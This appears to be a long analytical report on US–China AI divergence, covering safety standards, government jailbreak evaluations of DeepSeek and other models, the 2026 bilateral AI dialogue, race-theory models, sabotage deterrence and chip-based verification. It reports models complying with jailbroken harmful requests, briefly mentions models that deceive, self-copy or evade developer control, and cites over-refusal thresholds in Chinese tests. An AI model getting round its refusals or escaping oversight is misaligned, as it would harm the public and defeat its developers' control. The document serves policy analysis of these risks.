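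Export controls can unintentionally disrupt work on technical standards. When the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers didn't know whether showing Huawei a proposal in a standards meeting counted as an export, and some stopped contributing. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an exemption in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, makes the country's binding rules on AI services. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee whose working groups include officials, research institutes and companies, turns those rules into tests. Many of its documents are formally voluntary, but a company that needs the regulator's approval for a chatbot has good reason to follow them.

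The nearest American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has less power. It tests models and writes guidance, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The most detailed American safety rules are in companies' own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each ability would require, and the company can rewrite them when it likes.

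In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded official texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents, while the American ones relied on markets and voluntary frameworks. Counting mentions is a crude method, because a government can write about law often but rarely enforce it. The American documents also include an executive order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation made American policy more voluntary, so the contrast has probably grown.

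Technical formats have diverged less. MXFP4, the number format that helps DeepSeek's V4 run on Huawei chips, comes from a specification written by AMD, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Chinese cloud companies also support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way for models to use outside tools. The split is wider near the hardware, where Huawei and Nvidia connect chips differently and programmers have to adapt code written for Nvidia's CUDA to run on Huawei's CANN.

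Laws can also lead to separate technical formats, as they have for labels on AI-generated content. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI services to write an identifying field into the metadata of each file they generate. Adobe, Microsoft and other Western companies use C2PA, a voluntary standard that attaches a signed record of a file's origin. An image can carry both labels, so the same file can be used in both markets, but a company that sells in both has to maintain two labeling systems.

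### The rules compared

China has three main texts on AI safety. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. TC260's security requirements of February 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, explain how to test those services. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of dangers but is only guidance. TC260 and China's cyber emergency centre published version 2.0 of it in September 2025. The United States has no general federal law on the safety of AI models, but California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the largest developers.

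| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Public services must pass tests for political and other banned content | Companies set their own policies |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Guidance names the dangers but sets no pass mark | Companies set thresholds; California makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks |
| Loss of control | Guidance calls for human control and emergency shut-offs | Some company frameworks cover it; California's law includes models that evade control |
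| Open weights | No general approval needed to publish them | No general approval needed to publish them |
| Incident reports | Serious cybersecurity incidents within hours | California requires reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The rules differ most on content. Under the 2024 requirements, a Chinese developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions, including some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. American companies face nothing comparable, although a July 2025 executive order requires models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically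 neutral.

The two sides have moved closer on extreme risks. The 2024 Chinese requirements already advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological weapons. Version 2.0 of the framework covers these dangers at greater length and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. Two weeks later, California's governor signed SB 53, which covers much the same list of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. In 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, joined American companies in signing international safety commitments in Seoul. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "red lines" for frontier models, much like those of American companies.

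The remaining difference is what a company must do about a bad result. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a model as high-risk if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and requires safeguards before release. The Chinese framework grades risks by severity but doesn't specify a test result at which a laboratory must stop. But OpenAI can change its threshold by itself, whereas a Chinese regulator can refuse to approve a service.

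Neither country's rules do much about open weights. China's 2023 measures apply to public services, so a laboratory that only releases a model's weights for download may not need approval. American policy encourages developers to publish their weights. The reporting rules also overlap less than they seem to. China's deadlines for reporting incidents, four hours for most companies and one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, come from a general cybersecurity regulation. A model that deceived its developers wouldn't clearly count as an incident under that regulation, but California would require a report in some circumstances. Neither country requires a company to warn the other country's government.

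### What the tests found

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is the best-known comparison of how models behave in practice. In September 2025, CAISI reported results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. One test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, a result Anthropic also reports.

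The figure measures how easily someone can defeat the model's refusals. It doesn't show how the model responds to an ordinary malicious request or whether its answers would really help a criminal. Results from one jailbreak may not apply to others, since a model may resist one and fail against another. CAISI also ran the downloaded model on its own servers, so the test left out any filters in DeepSeek's app.

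DeepSeek had made a version of that last point two weeks before CAISI published, in its *Nature* paper on R1. The paper rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It reported much better results when a separate system screened the questions and answers, and recommended that anyone deploying the model add similar protection. This is a reasonable defence of DeepSeek's app but a weak one of the published parameters, because someone who wants help with a crime can leave the filter out.

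There are also reasons to doubt CAISI's neutrality. The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the chip controls. The White House's 2025 AI plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party positions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority and a warning against foreign AI. An agency with that mission may choose tests it expects Chinese models to do badly on. But it can't easily make up the numbers, because anyone can download R1-0528 and try the same jailbreak.

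An earlier test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania supports the finding about DeepSeek but weakens the case for treating it as a difference between Chinese and American models. In January 2025, they got the original R1 to answer all 50 harmful prompts they tried. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, answered 96% of them, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 26%. The gap between the two American models was therefore almost as wide as the gap between R1 and o1-preview.

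There is less public evidence on newer models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, gives no rates. The result suggests that the weakness isn't confined to DeepSeek or to 2025, but it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

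Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for those four dangers. The laboratories may do more testing than they publish, since a Chinese company sends its safety assessment to the regulator and has little to gain by publishing it. But unpublished tests can't reassure anyone abroad. Disclosure is also uneven in the United States. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI.

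### What happens when the rules differ

A model could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one without either test being wrong. Suppose it refuses 96 of 100 forbidden questions when asked plainly, which is enough to meet the Chinese threshold, but complies with 94 of 100 when a jailbreak is added. A Chinese official would call the model safe and an American official would call it dangerous, and they might argue for months before finding that their tests used different questions and asked them in different ways. One score can't be converted into the other, because results on the first test don't predict results on the second.

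Governments often deal with differing tests through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's certificates. For example, the United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of many drug factories, which saves companies a second inspection. CAISI and the Chinese regulator have no such arrangement. For now this has little effect on companies, because leading American chatbots aren't available in China and American rules don't require Chinese laboratories to pass a test. It matters more to countries that use both American and Chinese models. An official in Jakarta who wants to compare a Chinese model with an American one has to run new tests or trust documents from two sets of tests that measure different things.

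The third and more serious consequence is that under a partial split, in which open-weight models still move between the two countries, the country with stricter rules is exposed to models released under the laxer ones. This applies to American releases as much as to Chinese ones. Anthropic points out that users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, which makes its abilities available to any government or criminal. If nine developers in ten withhold a dangerous ability and the tenth publishes it, anyone can have it. A full split wouldn't solve the problem, since a ban on downloads would restrict honest companies much more than hackers.

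Whether the rules can still converge is disputed. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* summarises a study by three researchers at South China Normal University. They compared policy documents with benchmark scores for 13 models, chip supply data, patents and nearly 500,000 research papers, and concluded that the United States, China and Europe were on separate paths that might already be partly irreversible. They attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier investment makes changing course too expensive. They expect the outcome to be decided in the next two or three years, and propose minimum interoperability standards and a shared programme of safety research.

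Path dependence explains divergence in safety tests less convincingly than it does in chips. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, while safety tests consist mostly of questions, software and scoring instructions. A government could adopt another country's test for biological misuse within months. The obstacles are secrecy and politics, which can change much faster than a supply chain. In one scenario described by researchers, a serious accident forces the governments into hurried and chaotic coordination.

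### The dialogue planned for November 2026

The two governments began to discuss these questions in September 2026, when they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. At a summit in Washington shortly afterwards, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to hold the next dialogue session by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

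Trump and Xi may not have agreed on what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders accepted Trump's term "super intelligence". Chinese reports have mostly continued to call it artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if an agreement ever depended on which systems it covered.

Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The agenda was ambitious, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen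 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the more general Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cited Xinhua. Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

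Without definitions, the military pledge could mean very little. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who approves a week-long operation has been "involved", even if software then picks every target. On paper, the pledge goes further than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

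The leaders' conversation was separate from the dialogue between officials. 聯合新聞網 reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks. There appears to be no public confirmation that it took place. Three days before that date, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) was still proposing that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. On the public record, the dialogue has produced an agreement to set up an incident channel and a plan to compare testing practices, but no common test.

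### Does an American lead help or hinder safety talks?

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability. In its view, a leading country has leverage because it can grant or withhold things the other side wants. It also has time, since a laboratory that is a year ahead can spend two months on safety tests without being overtaken. Leverage helps only if China responds to pressure by cooperating, but the extra time can be used for testing without Beijing's help.

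The opposing view is that export controls, the main means of preserving the US lead, destroy the trust that safety talks need. A government cut off from advanced chips may see a proposal for common safety limits as another way to keep it behind. A laboratory that is behind also has a reason to cut back on testing to catch up, although the results of formal models of AI races depend on what each side knows about the other.

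American chip controls seem to have made talks on AI risks more difficult without preventing them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss those risks, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the meeting produced no joint measures. Yet six months later, after two years of chip controls, Xi agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

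Events in November 2026 test the leverage argument more closely. Three days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted there, thought China needed a good relationship with Trump to stop further export controls. If so, American pressure helped keep Xi talking, which would support the argument. But a government that talks mainly to avoid new restrictions may agree only to things that don't require it to give anything up.

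The structure of the talks makes it harder to keep safety separate from trade. Bessent leads the American side, and his department also wrote the rental rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The officials at the talks therefore have the authority to make a bargain, but they are also constantly tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or minerals. A breakdown in the trade truce could also end the AI talks.

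Part of the disagreement comes from treating an American lead and American controls as the same thing. A lead gained through better research wouldn't give China the same grievance as one gained through a new ban. A large lead may help talks while each new control harms them. If so, Washington would do best to enforce its existing rules and announce few new ones around the time of a meeting. Bessent values the lead even without an agreement. He called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

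Whether a large American lead prevents agreement may also depend on what the two sides are negotiating. In 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union, the two countries set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The weaker side gives up little by agreeing to a warning channel, but if it accepts a limit on capability, it agrees to stay behind for good. Everything that Washington and Beijing are known to have discussed in 2026 is closer to the hotline than to the missile limits. A large American lead may not prevent agreements of that sort, but it may still rule out more demanding ones.

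As a modest next step, CAISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same jailbreak on one American and one Chinese open-weight model and publish their results. The parameters are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a secret, and any difference between the results would come from the method alone.

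## What each side can see of the other's progress

Officials in Washington and Beijing can easily test the same open-weight model because both can download it. It is harder for them to learn how many chips the other side has, what its unreleased models can do and how it plans to use them. Trade provides some of this information, because a company that sells to a country learns what that country buys.

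American analysts can study the best Chinese open-weight models directly but have to guess how many chips China has. Chinese analysts can read in quarterly accounts how much Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend, but leading American laboratories don't offer their services in China. Outsiders can't examine any laboratory's unreleased models.

### Nine channels

| Channel | What it reveals | What decoupling does to it |
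|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs data | How many chips a country imports, and which | The record shrinks as China buys at home or smuggles |
| Chip teardowns | Who made a chip, how, and with whose parts | Samples become harder to buy |
| Papers and shared authors | Methods, sometimes the hardware | Publishing continues, but sensitive work may go quiet |
| Open weights | What a finished model can do | Little, unless developers stop publishing |
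| Benchmarks | How released models rank | Closed models become harder to test |
| Cloud customers | Who trains, when and on how many chips | Chinese work moves to Chinese providers |
| Staff movement | Know-how and plans that nobody writes down | Visa refusals and travel warnings reduce it |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power supply | The view stays the same, but the chips inside are less familiar |
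| Espionage | Potentially anything, but unreliably | Fewer foreign suppliers and staff have access, while the motive to spy grows |

The loss of visibility is clearest in customs data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how analysts use trade records to find countries that re-export chips. For example, if a country imported twice as many AI servers as its data centres could power, the surplus probably went elsewhere. But an Ascend processor made in Shanghai with Chinese memory and installed in Guizhou never crosses a border, so it doesn't appear in these records.

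American officials underestimated China's 2025 chip production by at least a factor of four, even though Huawei was still using Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and these imports left records abroad.

Estimates of China's total compute are no more certain, and run from about 2 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Even if everything else in Epoch AI's estimate is right, its range for smuggled chips means the total could be anywhere between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Across that range, the five largest American owners of compute would have had between five and nine times as much as China.

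### TechInsights

A teardown can correct some of these errors. Engineers open a chip's package, photograph the silicon and measure its circuits, which differ slightly between manufacturers. From a few samples they can usually tell who made the processor and the memory. TechInsights, a Canadian company, used these methods to find silicon made by TSMC in Huawei's AI processors, and American authorities investigated a possible breach of the export controls.

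China's Commerce Ministry put TechInsights and 13 other foreign organisations on its unreliable entity list on 9 October 2025, the same day it announced its widest rare-earth rules. Liu reported that the listing bars them from operating in China, trading with Chinese companies or making new investments there. The ministry may have wanted to keep Huawei's suppliers secret, or to gain another bargaining chip before Trump and Xi met later that month, and the timing fits both explanations.

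The listing makes teardowns slower and more expensive but can't prevent them, because TechInsights needs only a few chips and could get them through someone else. AI processors are harder to get than Huawei's phones, which anyone can buy in a shop. Huawei ships the processors in cabinets to customers it knows, and exports few of them. A Chinese reseller who supplies TechInsights now also runs a legal risk.

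A teardown also can't show how many chips a factory makes. About 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950 fit on a standard wafer, and each processor needs two. A wafer yields about 25 processors if 35% of the dies work and about 36 if half do. An analyst who knows the design and the exact number of wafers could still misjudge output by nearly half.

### Papers, people and customers

Research is still fairly open. Jin and colleagues report that China publishes more AI papers than any other country. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined cross-border patent applications in about 39,000 technical fields from 2015 to 2020. It found no significant overall effect of US–China friction, but clear damage in a limited number of fields. These tended to be fields that relied on basic science, where American strength was concentrated and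 the gap between the two countries was narrow. AI seems to fit that description, and the data end two years before the main chip controls, so the lack of an overall effect is only mildly reassuring.

Authors also choose what to disclose. DeepSeek reported how many chips it used to train V3, but readers can't infer from that how many it owned. Missing publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

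Researchers know things that their papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself promotes secrecy. If so, each side would see less of the other's progress even if trade continued.

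Cloud companies may have the most detailed view. Ansari notes that they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. In one set of tests, software using such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. The November 2026 rule on rented chips requires suppliers to collect data centres' customer records. But if the rule works, it will also drive Chinese laboratories to providers in China, whose records the US government can't demand.

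### Buildings seen from above

Satellites can photograph a data centre without permission, and infrared images show the heat it gives off. Ansari explains that analysts can turn an estimate of power use into a rough estimate of computing. The method can't separate AI from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and no published study gives its rate of false alarms. It also misses small projects. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, while a leading laboratory's cluster needs hundreds of times as much.

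Separate hardware makes estimates of a data center's computing capacity from its power use less reliable, because Huawei's CloudMatrix uses far more energy for the same work than Nvidia's racks do, and probably far more than Huawei's own newest chips. An analyst who knows exactly how much power a data center uses, but not which chips it contains, can misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or three.

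### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of AI races in which more information makes the race less safe. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety effort between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety effort. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

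A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the equilibrium safety efforts are:

- **Nobody knows any capability:** µ ÷ 2e
- **Each team knows only its own:** its capability ÷ (1 + e)
- **Both teams know both:** for the winner, its lead ÷ e

None of these can exceed 1. The table applies the formulas to an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1.5.

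| What the teams know | Winner's safety, 1.2 against 0.8 | Winner's safety, 1.4 against 0.2 | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Their own capability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 0.40 | 1.00 | 52% |

In the close race, knowing both capabilities is dangerous because the leader's safety effort can't exceed its lead. If the team with a capability of 1.2 chose a safety effort of 0.5, it would score 0.7. The rival, with a capability of 0.8, would then cut its own safety effort below 0.1 to win, because losing is worth nothing to it. In the lopsided race, the weaker team can't win, so the leader can take every precaution. Averaged over all possible pairs, the harm from knowing both capabilities in close races slightly outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones.

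The risk is 50% with private information and 52% with public information, a difference that hardly justifies a policy of secrecy and that other inputs can reverse. With a maximum capability of 3, the risk is 15% when each team knows only its own capability and 30% when both know both. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, it falls from 56% to 42% when capabilities become public. In all these cases, the teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was, but it describes today's laboratories much less well.

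### Luck, hostility and the chance to respond

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, using a number called decisiveness to set how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. In their formula, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and over 99% at 50.

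In the illustrated case, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead rather than luck determines the winner, is below about 6, and riskier when it is above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners only slightly improves even a closely matched state's chance of winning, so both states keep their precautions. The 2013 warning therefore applies best to races where a tiny lead determines the winner.

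One of the main disagreements between the scenarios is how decisive a lead in AI would be. *AI 2027* suggests that AI systems could soon take over AI research and make a lead of a few weeks permanent. A lead would be much less decisive if rivals kept catching up within months and customers kept using both countries' models. People who expect a sudden takeoff therefore have more reason to worry about publishing how close the race is.

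The United States and China look far apart in compute but close in model capability. On this theory, better information about compute would tend to calm the race, while a benchmark showing their models to be nearly equal would tend to speed it up.

A large gap between rivals can encourage caution, but hostility can cancel that effect. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same line of work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this, though a simplified game is weak evidence about governments.

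In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the other does. Letting the sides respond to each other changes the value of information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both gain from better technology but share the risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Each can stop for good, and its rival learns of this after a delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to its rival's risks until the rival notices. Under the model's conditions, racing forever is not an equilibrium if each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped.

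When trust is moderate, faster detection can make a laboratory less willing to stop first. Suppose it thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If confirming that the rival had stopped would take a year, the laboratory might stop first and hope the rival did the same. If confirmation took only a month, it would lose little by waiting, and might carry on until it saw the rival stop. The rival can reason in the same way. Even faster detection restores the incentive to stop first, because the rival would respond almost immediately. If trust is low enough, both laboratories race to disaster in every equilibrium.

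Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that firms can pause and resume development, and that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. Suppose two firms agree to develop at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. If its progress stays hidden for three months, it gains a lead of six weeks of full-speed work, and if it stays hidden for a year, the lead is six months. Longer delays therefore make cheating more tempting. This matters for the US and China because open weights and benchmarks, the channels that survive decoupling best, reveal a model only after release. Both studies are about companies, though the two economists think the results may apply to countries.

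### The missile gap

The best-known example of a race with poor information about a rival's progress began in 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

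Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev bluffed to make the Americans think they were hopelessly behind and give up, but because he didn't prove his claim, they built faster. Chinese and American companies also make claims that outsiders can't check, such as Huawei's figures for its largest clusters. A company that exaggerates to win customers may unintentionally alarm a foreign government.

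But correcting the mistake didn't stop the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead by ten to one. The factories, budgets and military plans that the error had helped to justify stayed in place. A government could likewise go ahead with data centres it had approved to match a Chinese cluster, even after learning that the cluster was half the reported size.

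Accurate information can also start a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead. The United States gave new priority to a satellite programme it had neglected and launched its own satellite four months later.

### Why a sabotage threat needs visibility

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each state would know this and so would not try for dominance.

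A state's threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if the state can tell in time that the project is becoming dangerous, which data centre to attack, and whether the attack worked. A state with poor visibility might miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that rumours alone could make one state fear that another was hardening its data centres against attack. They recommend espionage and agreed verification to keep deterrence stable.

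According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for foreign governments to follow their progress and sabotage them. A company can't easily achieve both, since a defence against a skilled criminal gang also slows a foreign spy.

Decoupling would probably upset this balance. A data centre with Chinese chips, Chinese networking and Huawei's CANN software contains fewer products that American agencies know well, and American data centres are also removing Chinese equipment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, points out that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of a missile strike. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and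 risking war, perhaps on the basis of a satellite image.

### Verification under separate hardware

An agreement to limit AI would need ways to check compliance, and many proposals use the chips themselves. To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. If a chip supposedly in Singapore were really in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds instead of one or two. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware.

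A location check depends on the verifier trusting a secret key inside the chip. Nvidia can install such keys and keep a register of its sales, but American law can't make Huawei do either. American location checks and sales records would not cover chips made wholly in China. As Huawei's share of Chinese computing rose, even perfect tracking of Nvidia's chips would cover less of the total.

Ansari quotes an estimate that meters counting the calculations a chip performs would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, the meters would be widespread between 2031 and 2034. Ansari argues that governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to change that.

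Attempts to monitor the other side can also speed up decoupling. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having any. Chinese officials who fear that Washington could track or disable American chips have a reason to prefer Huawei's, even if the American chips are better and contain no tracker or kill switch.

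Separate hardware would also complicate checks on training. In one proposal, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector reruns a few segments to check whether each leads from one copy to the next. Different chips round numbers and order additions differently, so rerunning a segment from Huawei's Ascend chips on Nvidia chips wouldn't give exactly the same result. Inspectors would need either Huawei's chips or an agreed margin of error, and a dishonest developer might hide small changes within that margin. Ansari describes a proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but it would avoid the mismatch only if it included both kinds of chip.

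Inspectors could still visit data centres, count the cabinets and read the electricity meters. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with current technology, whoever makes the chips, but it requires the host's consent and shows only one building on one day. If inspectors also measured the speed of a few Ascend chips chosen at random, they could estimate compute from the number of cabinets. China would have to let foreigners examine its chips openly, roughly as TechInsights did without its agreement.

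### Visibility without trade

The Cold War is the strongest evidence that rivals can see each other's progress without trading. American companies sold almost nothing to Soviet missile factories, but the United States learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had, largely from Corona satellites, which began returning film in August 1960. In 1972 the two governments signed arms agreements that relied on each side's own satellites to verify compliance and forbade interference with them. A frontier data centre is at least as hard to hide as a missile silo because it needs substations and a cooling plant.

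The two countries also reveal more than the Soviet Union did. Chinese laboratories publish models and papers because they want users and recruits, and some answer to shareholders. American companies disclose their spending and apply publicly for planning permission. Trade was always an imperfect source of information, as the smuggling estimates show.

Counting data centres by satellite is less informative than counting missile silos, because a silo holds one missile, while two data centres that look identical from above can differ several times over in computing power. Satellites also can't tell whether a cluster is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The sources of information that survive decoupling reveal large buildings and finished products much better than they reveal what is in the buildings or what the next product will do, which is where a surprise would come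 from.

Huawei's production offers a fair test of how well analysts can track China's chip industry from outside. In 2027, IDC or another firm will probably publish a count of the Ascend chips made in 2026, which analysts can compare with Epoch AI's forecast. Once Huawei uses up its stock of foreign memory, forecasters will have fewer foreign records to rely on. If their forecasts stay close to later counts, analysts can track the industry well enough without foreign companies selling to it, but another fourfold error would suggest that they can't.

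Huawei's planned cluster of 256,000 processors could be used to test how well outsiders can judge computing power from satellite images and power use. Several teams could make estimates before Huawei published measurements, then compare their estimates with the published figures. Laboratories and government institutes could also record how good they expect the other country's next AI model to be. If these forecasts were regularly wrong by six months or more, neither government should base a decision to race, pause or sabotage on its estimate of the lead.

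## What a split costs the world economy in peacetime

The cost of duplicating chips and data centres falls mainly on the AI industry. A wider split would also hurt countries that make no AI hardware. Goods would become more expensive because buyers would lose their cheapest suppliers, and ideas would spread more slowly because companies would learn less from foreign products. The price rise happens once, but slower learning adds to the loss every year, so it can do more damage over a couple of decades.

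### Dearer goods and slower ideas

Most standard trade models, however differently they describe companies, lead to roughly the same formula for the damage from dearer goods, as Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, point out. In its simplest form it is:

**loss from ending all trade = 1 − (domestic share of spending)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

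The elasticity measures how sharply trade falls when it gets more expensive, and it is high when buyers can easily find substitutes. A country that spends 80% of its money on its own goods would lose 4.4% of its income at an elasticity of 5, but 8.2% at 2.6.

This formula assumes that a country's technology stays the same whatever it imports. Góes and Bekkers drop that assumption. In their model, a manufacturer that buys a well-designed foreign component may copy or improve on the design, so a country's productivity depends on whose inputs it uses. In a simplified version with one industry, each supplying country, including the home country, adds this much to the yearly inflow of ideas:

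**(its share of inputs)^0.56 × (its productivity)^0.44**

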